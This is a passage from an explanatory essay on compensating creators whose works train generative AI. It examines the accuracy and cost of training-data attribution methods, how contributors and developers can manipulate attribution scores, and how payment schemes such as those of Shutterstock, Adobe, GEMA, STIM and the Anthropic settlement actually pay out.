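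The last row is closest to what a royalty would need because it covers pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. STRIDE keeps the model's weights fixed and learns small adjustments to the model's internal signals that imitate the effect of training on different subsets of the data. It then works out which documents best account for those effects. STRIDE's score of 0.17 on the largest model means it explains about 3% of the variation between subsets, compared with about 94% for MAGIC, which scored 0.97 in fine-tuning.

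LoGra is a gradient method meant to measure how much training texts influence a model's output. On the largest model, it scored 0.11, slightly less than the 0.13 of an off-the-shelf tool that only compares the meaning of texts.

If a frontier developer trains on 10 trillion tokens, it uses about 550 times as much text as Dagli and colleagues' largest model was trained on. They also ran STRIDE on models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, but only to give examples of influential passages. They did not check those examples by retraining.

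Quirke and colleagues ran one retraining check on a larger model, with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly about biology, and used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved its answers to a set of biosecurity questions. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens increased the model's error by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. MAGIC clearly found text that affected the answers, but the check doesn't show that it divided the credit correctly among the sources.

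### Results for music

Tracing output to training data should be easier for music than for general text, because the collections are smaller and the owners better known. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (*What's a Credit Worth?*, 2026) also simplified the task by crediting whole catalogues instead of songs. They used 22 catalogues with Stable Audio Open, an audio generator, and 100 with a model that writes melodies and harmonies. They compared each creator's attribution scores with the effect of retraining the model without that creator's catalogue.

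By the researchers' standard, the scores for nearly all creators were too noisy to support royalties. For six of the 22 audio catalogues, higher EK-FAC scores went with lower true contributions. Different methods sometimes ranked creators similarly but gave scores that differed by orders of magnitude. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 produce the same ranking as 100, 10 and 1, but if royalties were proportional to scores, the top creator would receive half the money under the first set and about 90% under the second.

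In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that some training music gets high attribution scores for almost every output. They fine-tuned four music models, with 0.4 to 3.3 billion weights, on 30,000 ten-second segments and generated 480 outputs from each model. They then split every score into parts common to all outputs, common to a group of outputs and specific to one output. The part common to all outputs accounted for 1% to 65% of the variation in scores, depending on the model and the attribution method.

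A royalty based on these scores would pay the same few segments whatever customers asked for. Han and colleagues found evidence that this reflects a real effect rather than a flaw in the methods. Models retrained without the 3,000 segments with the highest common scores were worse at producing all the outputs than models retrained without 3,000 random segments. The common part of a score is therefore closer to what a segment added to the model as a whole, so a scheme that divides subscription revenue should use that part. A scheme that charges for each song should use the specific part, which is closer to what the segment changed in that song.

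Han and colleagues also grouped generated songs by their influences and found that two songs in the same group shared a genre only 9% to 20% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. A scheme that paid folk musicians whenever someone generated a folk song would often pay people other than those whose recordings influenced the song most.

### What attribution would cost for a large model

Suppose a developer wants to divide a royalty pool among 1,000 catalogues, using a sample of 1,000 outputs to judge how much each catalogue contributed. The table gives rough estimates of the compute required, measured in full training runs, assuming the model reads its training data once. Under that assumption, computing a gradient for every document takes about as much compute as training the model.

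| Method | Cost in full training runs |
|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | more than 10³⁰⁰ |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | about 50,000 |
| MAGIC, each output separately | 3,000 to 5,000 |
| Leave-one-out | about 1,000 |
| MAGIC, all outputs together | 3 to 5 |
| Influence functions | about 1, plus the cost of approximating H |

If one training run costs $100 million, leaving out each catalogue in turn would cost about $100 billion, and tracing every output separately with MAGIC would cost $300 billion to $500 billion. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the cost of tracing by tracing 50 combinations of outputs instead of 500 individual outputs, then estimating the individual results. This cut the number of backward passes by 90%, but the score on the language model fell from 0.995 to 0.39.

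A royalty pool doesn't need a separate result for each output, though. Chen and colleagues point out that a single backward pass can trace any weighted combination of outputs, so a developer could trace the total for all 1,000 at once. Quirke and colleagues combined their biosecurity questions this way. The trace would cost as much as three to five training runs, or $300 million to $500 million. That is feasible, but it is about a third to a half of the roughly $1 billion a year that a 1% royalty on OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue would raise, and both companies release new models often. Nobody has demonstrated MAGIC on the whole pretraining of a large language model, and it would still give too little credit to works with near-duplicates.

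Running the calculation on a small model trained on the same data would take much less computation, but the results would be useful only if the shares carried over to the large model. Either way, the developer would have to do the work or let an auditor see the weights and the training data. *FU-AUTHOR* (2026) shows that a developer that controls the training can also shift TRAK and LoGra scores away from particular authors.

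Farchy and Blain conclude that attribution isn't worth its cost for general models, where any one collection has little effect. They see more promise in specialised models trained on a few well-identified catalogues. Later results support them, because the accurate methods have worked on fine-tuning data, where the collection is small and the developer knows its contents, but most authors' work goes into pretraining.

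## How accurate attribution must be to carry payments

A resale royalty needs almost no attribution. The auction house names the artist in its catalogue before the sale, so the money can go to the wrong person only if experts disagree about who made the work, the recorded nationality is wrong, or an heir is missing. Each problem affects a few payments, and a document usually resolves it.

No method for tracing a model's output to its training data comes close to that standard. But some music royalties have long relied on estimates, so a data royalty may not have to meet that standard either. How much error is acceptable depends mostly on the kind of error.

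### Nightclub royalties from a sample of venues

French nightclubs owe royalties on the music they play and are supposed to report every track, which is hard. SPRE collects royalties for performers and record producers, and its *Le boitier electronique* (2024) describes the alternative it agreed on with the trade. Boxes record the music played in a panel of clubs and music bars, and a contractor identifies the tracks by computer from four-hour recordings. The days and hours are random, and SPRE keeps them secret. It chose the panel after surveying 500 venues, so that each type of music would have its proper weight. Venues that agree to take a box pay 5% less, or 10% less if they also belong to a trade association that signed the agreement.

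Farchy and Blain put the panel at 120 venues. Sacem (2025), which uses the same system to pay songwriters and music publishers, puts it at 125. Sacem's contractor must identify at least 95% of the tracks.

If each venue supplies one recording a week, with 15 tracks an hour, the panel captures about 195,000 plays in each half-year, the period over which Sacem divides this money.

| Track's share of all plays | Expected detections | Typical error | Chance that the panel misses it |
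|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 195 | 7% | Almost none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 23% | Almost none |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 72% | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 226% | 82% |

The real errors are larger because plays at the same club resemble each other. The sample works well for hits but badly for rare tracks, whose writers usually get nothing and occasionally get far too much. If the panel is representative, though, these errors cancel out over the years.

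An AI service could sample its customers' requests in the same way. But a generated song, unlike a recording from a nightclub, usually contains no existing track that a computer can recognise, so any attribution is itself an estimate.

### Noise and bias

The score that an attribution method gives a contributor for one output has three parts:

score = true contribution + bias + noise

An administrator can reduce noise in attribution by averaging over many outputs, because the noise changes from one output to the next. Averaging does not reduce bias, which is the same in every output. Gradient methods, for example, tend to give too little credit to works that the model has learned well, whatever the customer asks for.

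Let ρ be the correlation, across contributors, between their scores on one output and their true contributions. If there is no bias, averaging n outputs raises the correlation to

√[ nρ² ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ²) ]

The squared correlation, ρ², is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between contributors. At a correlation of 0.3, that share is 9%. Error makes up the other 91%, about ten times as much. Averaging n independent errors divides their variance by n. The first column of results in the table is calculated this way, and the other two assume that part of the error variance is bias.

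| Outputs averaged | No bias | A tenth of the error is bias | Half of the error is bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

Without bias, even a poor method becomes very accurate after 100 outputs. With a little bias, it stops improving at 0.71.

The calculation assumes that the outputs are a random sample of what customers pay for. It treats each contributor's true contribution as constant, so any real variation between outputs counts as noise. It also assumes that errors on different outputs are independent, which is the least realistic assumption because all the outputs come from one model. *f-INE* (2025) shows that influence scores for the same data differ between training runs. If a contributor's work happened to matter unusually little in one run, that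 would affect every output of the resulting model. The error would remain however many of those outputs were averaged, though averaging over several models would reduce it. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) addresses this randomness by predicting how data changes the whole range of outputs that repeated training could produce.

This luck in the training run is an error only if the law pays for what a work would normally contribute. If the law instead pays for what the work did for the model that earned the money, which is the effect that Ilyas and Engstrom estimate, the royalty should reflect the luck.

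Published accuracy figures, such as the correlation of about 0.3 that TRAK reached on music, are a poor fit for the formula. That figure is a linear datamodeling score, which compares subsets of the training data instead of contributors. A method could score well by getting one dominant catalogue right and all the small ones wrong. It could also score badly even if every contributor's share were correct, because adding up individual scores ignores how works combine.

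Zhang and colleagues compared the 22 audio catalogues' scores with their true contributions clip by clip, which is closer to what a royalty requires. The average correlation was 0.19 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for image and audio generators. If the errors were independent, averaging over the 200 clips would raise 0.19 to about 0.94. However, the average rank correlation was only 0.05, which suggests that a few large contributions produced most of the agreement.

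### When scores beat equal shares

Equal shares misdirect money because some works contribute more than others, but paying in proportion to attribution scores also misdirects it because the scores contain errors. If the scores are on the right scale, paying by score is better than paying equal shares only when the errors vary less than the true contributions do. That happens when the correlation between the scores and the true contributions is above 1 ÷ √2, or about 0.71.

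An administrator can do better by combining the two rules. The best combination divides a fraction ρ² of the pool by score and the rest equally, so with a correlation of 0.3, only 9% of the pool should be divided by score. The table assumes that contributions and errors both follow bell curves.

| Correlation with true contributions | Misdirected money if paid by score (equal shares = 100) | Misdirected money with the best blend |
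|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 318 | 95 |
| 0.50 | 173 | 87 |
| 0.71 | 100 | 71 |
| 0.95 | 33 | 31 |

At a correlation of 0.3, paying by score misdirects more than three times as much money as paying equal shares. Averaging scores over many outputs fixes this if the errors are all noise. But if a tenth of the error is bias, the correlation stays below 0.71, and paying purely by score never beats equal shares, however many outputs the administrator samples.

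Zhang and colleagues reach a similar rule for a contract between one music service and one creator. The more precise the attribution, the more of the payment should be a royalty rather than a fixed fee. They measure precision by a signal-to-noise ratio, the variation in a creator's true contribution relative to the variation in the error. This ratio was about 0.05 for the median creator. It would have to rise 25- to 40-fold to provide half the benefit that perfect attribution would add over no attribution.

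Those numbers don't transfer directly to a pool, because Zhang and colleagues tested whether a creator's score rises and falls with their true contribution from clip to clip, whereas a pool requires comparing creators over a whole year. Their model also explains why services rarely offer royalties voluntarily. Creators dislike uncertain income, so a service that cares only about profit earns the most by paying a fixed fee and no royalty.

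### A hundred contributors among 100 million works

Even an attribution method with a very low error rate will credit mostly the wrong works when almost none of the works it checks contributed to the output. Suppose a model trained on 100 million works, and 100 of them contributed noticeably to a particular output. A method finds all 100 and wrongly credits only one in every 10,000 of the others. That is about 10,000 false credits, so 99% of the credits are wrong. If every credited work receives the same amount, the real contributors get 1% of the money.

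| False-positive rate | Works wrongly credited | Share of credited works that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 91% |

If the false credits fall on different works each time, they eventually spread evenly over the whole collection. The scheme then divides 99% of its money almost equally, which it could have done without any attribution. If the false credits keep falling on the same works, the owners of those works receive a steady income they did not earn.

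Some proposals pay only the works with the highest scores. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, study one such rule, which makes equal payments to a fixed number of top-scoring works for each output. They justify it by arguing that small contributions are the hardest to measure. The rule limits the number of false credits, but it helps only if real contributors score higher than false ones. If the 10,100 credited works in the example had similar scores, the top 100 would include about one real contributor.

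### Paying works, authors or catalogues

Scoring whole catalogues instead of single works reduces noise relative to the contribution being measured. Suppose each work contributes one unit and its score has a typical error of ten units. If the errors are independent, the error in a total grows only with the square root of the number of works, so a catalogue of 10,000 works contributes 10,000 units with a typical error of 1,000.

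| Unit of payment | Works | True contribution | Typical error | Error as share of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1,000% |
| Author | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Catalogue | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |

Fewer candidates also mean fewer false credits. With 1,000 catalogues and a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, a method would wrongly credit a catalogue only about once in every ten outputs.

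Bias doesn't shrink as more works are grouped together. If a method gives every folk song 30% too little credit, a folk label with a million songs also gets 30% too little. Noise does shrink, but the group has to be large before it becomes tolerable. The catalogues that Zhang and colleagues tested each contained between 10 and 50 tracks by a single artist, so they were closer to the author row of the table than to the catalogue row.

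Whoever divides the catalogue's share among individual contributors faces the same attribution problem on a smaller scale. A photo agency that receives €1 million can pay its photographers by the number of pictures, as image banks such as Shutterstock do. This is simple, but it pays the same for a picture that improved the model as for one that added nothing. Paying by author avoids some of this, but the administrator must know who made each work, including the anonymous ones.

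A society can divide money by convention when measurement is impossible, as Sacem does. A DJ who remixes other people's music receives one-twelfth of the royalty, and the works used share the other eleven-twelfths. A recognised jazz improviser receives a third of the royalty due to the original work. These fractions work because members know them in advance and can vote for a board that will change them.

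### When attribution is worth its cost

An administrator should use attribution only if

money misdirected by the simple rule − money misdirected by attribution > extra cost of attribution

Misdirected money is the sum of all overpayments, which equals the sum of all underpayments. In an invented example, a specialised model is trained on four archives that share a pool of €10 million.

| | Share of works | True contribution | Attribution score |
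|---|---|---|---|
| Archive A | 60% | 40% | 46% |
| Archive B | 25% | 25% | 21% |
| Archive C | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Archive D | 5% | 15% | 13% |

Dividing the €10 million pool by the number of works overpays archive A by 20% of the pool, or €2 million. Dividing it by attribution overpays the archive by 6%, or €600,000. Attribution therefore redirects €1.4 million to the contributors who are owed it, so it is worth using if it costs €500,000. With a pool of €3 million, it would redirect only €420,000, less than its cost. The break-even pool is about €3.6 million.

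This rule treats misdirecting a euro as equally bad as spending it on computing. That favors attribution, because misdirected money still reaches some contributor and money spent on computing doesn't. Someone who thinks misdirecting a euro is only half as bad as spending it on computing would want a pool of at least €7.1 million.

Farchy and Blain's test, which compares the cost of attribution with the money available to share, is too lenient because the administrator could also divide the money without attribution. For a large general model, a single MAGIC calculation might cost $300 million to $500 million. To justify that cost with a $1 billion pool, attribution would have to reduce misdirected money by 30% to 50% of the pool.

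Attribution also has to outperform proxies that are better than the number of works. Sacem collects flat fees from shops, cafés and hairdressers that play recorded music, but it doesn't ask for their playlists, because playlists would cost too much to process relative to the fees. It divides the money among works according to what they earned on the radio or at live events, whichever is higher. Each distribution covers more than 150,000 works. A data royalty could use book sales or citations, which are easy to count but may have little to do with what a model learned.

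The rule leaves out the benefit that attribution may keep creators with a distinctive style in a voluntary licensing scheme. They may leave if the scheme pays everyone the average, and Zhang and colleagues argue that they are the hardest creators for a service to replace. Under a compulsory royalty, creators couldn't leave, so this benefit would disappear.

### Copied works and split identities

Once scores determine payments, contributors have a reason to raise their scores, and the simplest way is to copy their own data. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) points out that the Shapley value has this weakness. If two owners have identical archives, one can raise its share from half to two-thirds by registering its archive twice, or to ten-elevenths by registering it ten times.

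*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. One party supplied 0s and 8s, and another supplied 2s and 8s and then added up to four copies of its own data. When payments depended on the model's accuracy, the copier's total payment rose with each copy and the honest party's fell. When payments depended on a measure of value designed to resist copying, the two totals stayed equal.

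*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) instead changes how the rule weights groups of contributors. One of its solutions is the Banzhaf value, which averages what a contributor adds to every possible group of the others, counting each group equally. Suppose A and B own identical archives, and either archive alone is worth 60.

| | A receives | B receives | Unassigned |
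|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| A registers twice | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| A registers three times | 22.5 | 7.5 | 30 |

A gains nothing by copying, although B still loses. This protection works only if the administrator can leave some of the pool unassigned. If it has to pay out the whole pool in proportion to these values, A's second registration again raises its share from one half to two-thirds. The rule also doesn't stop someone who contributes nothing original from profiting. If B were the only owner, B would receive 60, but a newcomer who copied B's archive would take 30 of that.

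A contributor can also increase its share by splitting real data between several companies, without copying anything. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack. It works when additional data brings diminishing returns. Suppose a model scores 60 with one picture, 80 with two, 90 with three and 95 with four, and two owners hold two pictures each. Each owner's Shapley value is 47.5. If one owner puts each picture in a separate company, that owner's total rises to 53.3 and the other's falls to 41.7.

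Lee and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the image generator Stable Diffusion on 30 logo images from each of four brands. They then split Google's and Sprite's images into groups of 20 and 10. Both brands' shares rose, and each received more than Vodafone even for images the model generated when prompted for a Vodafone logo.

Their solution is to calculate a Shapley value for every item and add up the values in each group. They prove that no other rule satisfies their five fairness conditions, one of which is that a group's payment mustn't depend on how others divide their data. They also provide a faster way to estimate the totals, but it still requires the model's score on many subsets of the data, which is the computation that scoring whole catalogues was supposed to avoid. A law that treats companies under common ownership as one contributor would require less computation, though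 it wouldn't catch owners who hide their connections. The method also doesn't prevent copying by itself. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates first and describe a general defence against both attacks as an open problem.

### Data made to score highly

Contributors can also alter their works in ways that people hardly notice. Wang and colleagues studied a contributor who supplies data for the next version of a model and can query the current one. The contributor makes small changes to each item until the current model becomes less confident about it. Many attribution methods give high scores to unusual data, so the altered items earn more once the developer trains on them.

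| Model and attribution method | Share of the data | Share of payments before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple digit classifier, influence function | 0.98% | 0.98% | 6.31% |
| Small neural network for digits, TRAK | 0.98% | 1.12% | 6.68% |
| ResNet-18 image classifier, TRAK | 0.98% | 0.95% | 1.76% |
| Small language model trained on Shakespeare, TRAK | 0.13% | 0.35% | 0.92% |

In all tests of this attack, the attacker's share rose to between 185% and 644% of its original size. Random changes of the same size raised it by at most about a third. The models were small, and the gains were lowest on the largest image classifier, so the results don't show how well the attack would work on a frontier model. But the attacker needed no access to the training data or the scores.

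*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness when several organisations, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. One participant generated artificial examples of categories missing from its own data and trained on them too. Its measured contribution rose while the shared model's accuracy stayed about the same, and the shares of most honest participants fell.

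Developers have the opposite incentive. In *FU-AUTHOR*, researchers at Dartmouth College trained a small language model on 20 old books and treated 15 as earning royalties and five as free. An independent auditor with the real model and data calculated the payments. After the initial training, the developer trained the model further on the 15 royalty-earning books and made it partly unlearn the free ones. It used only ordinary techniques and didn't know the auditor's method. Gradient methods tend to give more credit to text that a model has learned less well, so credit moved to the free books.

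| | Authors' share under TRAK | Authors' share under LoGra | Next-word accuracy on the authors' books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | $0.72 of each $1 | $0.72 | 68% |
| Further training on the authors' books | $0.65 | $0.67 | 61% |
| Further training and mild unlearning | $0.47 | $0.61 | 58% |
| Further training and stronger unlearning | $0.26 | $0.60 | 48% |

The researchers argue that the developer kept the value of the authors' work, because another language model could more easily identify which book the output resembled. The fall in accuracy undermines that argument, since few companies would damage a product this much to save a small royalty. Still, further training alone reduced the authors' pay, and companies have legitimate reasons to train a model further. Dividing the money equally among the books would have given the authors $0.75 whatever the developer did after training.

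An independent auditor is therefore necessary, but not enough. Zhang and colleagues show that creators who report their own scores can gain by making those scores look steadier than they are, and that no contract combining a fixed fee with a royalty proportional to the score can prevent this. The auditor therefore has to calculate the scores, and should probably also compare them before and after the final stages of training. It should also keep its sample of requests secret, as SPRE does with its recording times, because nobody can tailor a work or a model to requests they can't predict. Secrecy wouldn't stop the attack that Wang and colleagues describe, which doesn't depend on knowing the sample.

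### Contesting a payment

An artist who thinks a resale royalty is too low needs the sale price and a copy of the rates. A contributor who wanted to contest a payment based on attribution would need much more:

1. A list of the contributor's works in the training collection.
2. The attribution method, its settings and the sample of outputs.
3. The contributor's score, with a margin of error.
4. For a serious dispute, the result of retraining without the contributor's works.

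The margin of error may decide a dispute over a payment. If a photographer receives €400 and the standard error is €300, the true figure could plausibly be anything from zero to almost €1,000, so the photographer couldn't show that €400 was too low, nor could the developer show that it was right. Retraining would give a better estimate, but for a large model it would cost millions of times more than the sum in dispute. Only a collecting society or a large publisher could afford such a challenge, and only for a small model or a large catalogue.

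A high attribution score would not prove a legal claim. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which presents a method for image generators, warns that scores alone don't establish "copying or entitlement to compensation" and that users should weigh them alongside independent evidence.

The first item on the list would be enough for a royalty based on the number of works. A photographer who finds only 900 of 1,000 licensed pictures on the developer's list can point to the delivery records for the other 100.

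## What schemes that already pay contributors have delivered

Most organisations that pay training data contributors base payments on the number of works, and sometimes also on how well those works sold, rather than on attribution. The payments on record are mostly small, and several of the best-known schemes have published their terms but no payment figures.

### Image libraries

Shutterstock, which licenses stock photographs, began selling image collections for AI training in 2021. It tells contributors that they receive an average of 20% of this revenue, divided according to how much of each contributor's content and metadata (such as keywords and descriptions) the buyers' datasets contain. The money goes into a Contributor Fund, which pays out when enough has built up. Shutterstock records which images it put in each dataset, but contributors' accounts don't list them, so contributors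 can't check the count. Contributors have been able to keep their work out of future datasets since January 2023, and about 1% have done so.

The early payments averaged $0.0078 per image, according to PhotographyTalk, or $78 for a portfolio of 10,000. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023) reports a median of $0.0069 per image in data from the stock photographer Robert Kneschke. Kneschke multiplied this by the 615 million images in Shutterstock's library to estimate a total payout of $4.24 million. He should have used the average instead of the median, which would give about $4.8 million.

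Later payments may have been larger. RightsTech's *The Silent Collapse* (2025) puts Shutterstock's AI licensing revenue at $104 million in an item about its 2024 results, though the figure may be for 2023. At the stated rate of 20%, contributors would receive $20.8 million. Spread over 615 million images, that is 3.4 cents each, or $338 per 10,000. Shutterstock may have paid more or less than this. At that rate it keeps about 80% of the revenue, whereas DACS keeps 15% of a resale royalty, though Shutterstock also has to find the buyers and assemble the datasets.

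Most of the money that Shutterstock's fund pays contributors is a share of a dataset's sale price, not a royalty on later use. A contributor earns nothing extra when a model trained on the dataset becomes popular, unless the buyer's contract provides for it. The fund also receives money from images that customers generate and download on Shutterstock's site, and that part depends on later sales.

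Adobe trained the first commercial version of Firefly, its family of image and video generators, on its stock library and on openly licensed and public-domain material. It pays the library's contributors a yearly bonus, and paid the fourth on 17 September 2026. Adobe says the bonus depends on the works it considered for training in the year to 2 June 2026 and on how many licences those works sold in the same period. Adobe sets the amount at its discretion and gives contributors no way to opt out. For the first bonus, Adobe (2023) counted every image a contributor had ever had approved, but gave more weight to licences.

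Adobe doesn't publish the formula for its bonus. If it paid one cent per work and ten cents per licence, a photographer with 10,000 pictures would receive $400 if they sold 3,000 licences and $110 if they sold 100. Sales are only a rough guide to what the model learned, and they can be faked. Adobe warns that it may cancel the bonus of anyone who inflates their downloads.

Forum users reported modest sums for Adobe's 2025 bonus, including around $400 for 10,000 photos, or four cents a photo, according to RedShark News. That $400 is a little over 2% of visual artists' median income in 2024, which was £12,500 according to Apollo's *Why is the world’s largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, and few artists have 10,000 photos in a stock library. For three months, Adobe lowered the minimum withdrawal for bonus recipients from $25 to $1, which suggests that many bonuses were very small.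 Adobe can make such small payments because it already has an account for each contributor and can add the bonus to the balance.

Getty Images promised in September 2023 to pay the contributors whose work it used to train its image generator. It told Gizmodo that it would share the tool's profits every year, based on how many files each contributor had uploaded and how much they earned from ordinary licensing. Of the three schemes, Getty's is the closest to a downstream royalty. But in November 2024 the stock photographer Alex (2024) complained that Getty still hadn't said when it would pay or how much. A reader later commented that the money had come and was "just pennies". Getty Images (2025) told the US government that creators receive "an ongoing royalty" from its models, but didn't give an amount in that passage.

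| Library | What decides a contributor's share | Reported payment for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock, early payments | Amount of content in the datasets sold | $78 |
| Adobe, 2025 | Number of works and licences sold | About $400 |
| Getty | Number of files and past licensing income | No figure |

Video seems to pay better. Kaptur, a site about the photography business, reports that the broker Troveo had paid video owners more than $5 million by late 2025 and had over 2,400 licensors. That averages about $2,100 each if all of them were paid. Troveo sells in bulk to a few AI companies, so it negotiates prices with them. Kaptur argues that brokers like this have no reason to sign up ordinary photographers, because handling each contract and payment would cost more than the pictures bring in.

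### Songwriters' licences

The German songwriters' society GEMA announced its terms for generative AI in September 2024. In *Two components*, GEMA asks for 30% of a service's net income, including subscriptions, with a minimum payment that rises with how much music the service generates, so a free music generator would owe something too. The charge applies to any generative service operating in Germany, wherever the developer trained the model. GEMA also wants a second payment when someone uses the generated music, for instance as background music, and says this should at least match the rate for music written by people.

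GEMA's examples suggest that "net income" means revenue after some deductions, although the term often means profit. A service with €10 million of revenue and €1 million of profit would owe €3 million if charged on revenue and €300,000 if charged on profit. GEMA represents composers, lyricists and music publishers, so record companies could ask for a further share for their recordings.

GEMA's first AI product doesn't test these terms. In July 2026, GEMA launched a training dataset called PLAI and named one customer, Klangio, whose software turns recordings into sheet music. Klangio uses about 178,000 sound files. GEMA offers the dataset only for tools whose output doesn't compete with the music they train on. It promises rightholders "proportionate, appropriate remuneration", but its announcement doesn't state a price or a payout.

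GEMA has gone to court over generators that do compete. On 31 July 2026 it largely won a case in Munich against the song generator Suno over six songs, including "Mambo No. 5" (*KI-Urteil*, 2026, on the German music site laut.de). Suno may not copy those songs or train on them without permission, and it has to disclose the related profits. The ruling isn't final, and the court hasn't settled damages.

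STIM, the Swedish songwriters' society, has a signed licence for music generation. CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence* names the first licensee as Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that lets fans and musicians make covers and AI-generated songs. Licensees owe one payment for training and another for the music their users generate, and STIM divides the two differently:

1. The training money goes in equal shares to all the works in the licence.
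2. The money from generated music goes to the works that influenced each song, as estimated by attribution software.
3. If the software isn't reliable enough, STIM instead divides the second payment according to how the service used the works in its training data.

If a service paid €50,000 to train on 1,000 songs (invented figures), each song would earn €50 under the first rule, whether or not it affected the service's later output.

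The launch statement said that attribution software from the company Sureel could trace every output to the works that influenced it and make revenues "auditable in real time". STIM's own guidance is more cautious, calling attribution "a relatively new and untested method". Licensees must submit an analysis every month, initially so that STIM can evaluate the technology. STIM requires the software but has not committed to paying by its results, which is a sensible precaution given how poorly such methods have done on music.

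STIM's *License for AI services* sets out many conditions but no rates. A developer needs a new licence each time it retrains the model, so contributors could be paid again for each version. The first licence covers only songwriters and publishers whom STIM asked individually, starting with recordings from the Cora Music catalogue. Since 1 June 2026, STIM has managed AI rights for all its members unless they opt out, but it says it will license a work only if the creator approves that particular work (STIM, 2026). This protects members who object to AI, though it could keep the repertoire small. STIM doesn't appear to have published what it has paid out.

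Other music schemes are at an early stage. LANDR, which distributes independent musicians' recordings, said in 2026 that it would soon make its first payouts from licensing music to AI companies, according to Sound On Sound's *LANDR expand Fair Trade AI programme*. It also set aside $1 million for advances, which musicians can take while keeping a share of later revenue. These would suit musicians who can't afford to wait for an uncertain royalty. The Canadian society SOCAN adopted attribution software in July 2026, but Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) describes payment as a later step. In November, the distributor Symphonic agreed to license music to the AI company Sonilo. Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) says questions remain about the royalties.

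All these licences depend on AI companies wanting them. The Australasian music society APRA AMCOS told an Australian parliamentary committee that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material there in four years. The music societies have signed licences mainly with small companies, so even a 30% rate may produce little money.

### The Anthropic settlement

The largest known payment to authors came from a lawsuit. Three writers sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on their books was fair use, which requires no permission or payment under US copyright law. But he held that Anthropic could be liable for building a library of pirated copies. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, before legal fees.

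Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors covers past conduct and doesn't license future training. It isn't a royalty, because the amount doesn't depend on what Claude earns. A 1% royalty would have raised the same amount once total revenue reached $150 billion, and would have continued after that.

The price per book doesn't measure the book's contribution either. At $3,000, a book earned almost 400,000 times as much as an image did in Shutterstock's early payments. This is partly because a book contains far more material than a photograph, but mainly because Anthropic risked losing far more at trial. American courts can award between $750 and $150,000 for each registered work that someone deliberately copies without permission.

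The money could be divided by the number of books because lawyers could identify each book. A book qualified only if it had a standard identifying number, such as an ISBN, and its owner had registered the copyright in time. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and the rules on duplicates and registration excluded most of them. Very few web pages would meet these conditions.

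Legal pressure on developers has since increased. In September 2026 a US appeals court rejected a fair use defence in a case about AI training data for the first time, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). Thomson Reuters brought the case against Ross Intelligence, which had used summaries from Thomson Reuters' legal database to build a competing research tool. The ruling should help contributors most when an AI product competes with their own.

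In Britain, Publishers' Licensing Services opened an opt-in collective licensing scheme for books, journals and magazines in March 2026, according to Kaptur. At that time neither DACS nor PICSEL, which represents photographers, had launched a licence for AI training. Kaptur explains that text came first because publishers already had catalogues showing who owned what.

### Paying for retrieval

A service that looks up documents while answering a question has something better than a count of works. It typically works like this:

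1. The user asks a question, and the service searches an index of web pages or licensed articles.
2. It selects a few documents and copies passages from them into the text it gives the model.
3. The model writes an answer from those passages, usually with links to the sources.
4. The service can record which documents it found, which passages it supplied and which sources the answer cited.

The record in the fourth step is a retrieval log, and royalties can be based on it much as radio royalties are based on a list of songs played. Suppose a service gives 10 million answers in a month, uses four documents for each answer and sets aside €400,000 for publishers. It has used documents 40 million times, so each use earns the publisher one cent. A newspaper whose articles were used a million times receives €10,000.

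A trained model produces no such record, because it answers from its weights without opening any document, so there is nothing to count.

Retrieval also makes it easy to test what a document contributed, because the service can remove the document and generate the answer again. The equivalent test for a document used in training requires training the whole model again. Publishers have more bargaining power over retrieval than over training, because they can withdraw their articles from a search index but not from a model that has already been trained on them.

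A log counts uses but doesn't measure how much each source influenced the answer. The model may ignore a passage it received, or it may answer from its training and cite a page that happens to agree. If five newspapers carry the same agency report, which of them gets paid depends on the search program's ranking. The company that owes the money also owns the log, so publishers would need an auditor to check it.

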